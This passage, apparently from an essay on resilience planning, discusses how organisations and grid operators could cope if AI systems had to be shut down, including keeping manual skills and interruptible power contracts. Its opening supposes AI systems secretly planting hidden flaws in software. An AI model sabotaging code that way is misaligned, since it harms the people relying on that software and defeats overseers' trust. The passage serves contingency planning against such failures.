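Local models don't help if AI itself has to be switched off. If a government stops AI systems because they have been planting hidden flaws in software, a local model of similar origin may have the same fault. People might keep using their own copies anyway. None of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed is addressed to the websites that distribute models, so officials would have trouble reaching copies that people had already downloaded. Their continued use would keep some hospitals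 running but make the shutdown less complete.

An organisation with spare AI can therefore keep fewer people in practice for ordinary failures. It should separately work out how many it would need if it lost all AI, including the spares.

### When there is no old skill to keep

Practice can't preserve human skill at tasks that only AI has been able to do. Suppose an AI system lets a grid operator load its power lines to 95% of their limit, because it predicts flows faster than any person could. Before AI, operators could safely load them to only 80%.

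The operator could try to learn the new method by having its engineers study the AI's decisions while it is still working and look for rules that people could apply. Those rules might be enough to reach 85%. This is worth trying where the result matters a great deal, but it may fail, and somebody would have to test the rules without AI before relying on them.

The company could also keep the old method ready by maintaining its instruments and procedures and having controllers practise running the grid at 80% several times a year. That would protect most customers, but as long as the company had promised power up to 95%, controllers would have to cut some customers off without warning.

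To avoid that, the operator could limit how much depends on the AI by selling the capacity between 80% and 95% only to customers who agree to lose it at short notice. Data centres that run AI would suit this well, since they would need much less power after a loss of AI. The operator would earn less from interruptible contracts, so a regulator would probably have to require them. The regulator would have to act before the lines filled up, because a factory that has been promised an uninterrupted supply has no reason to buy a generator.
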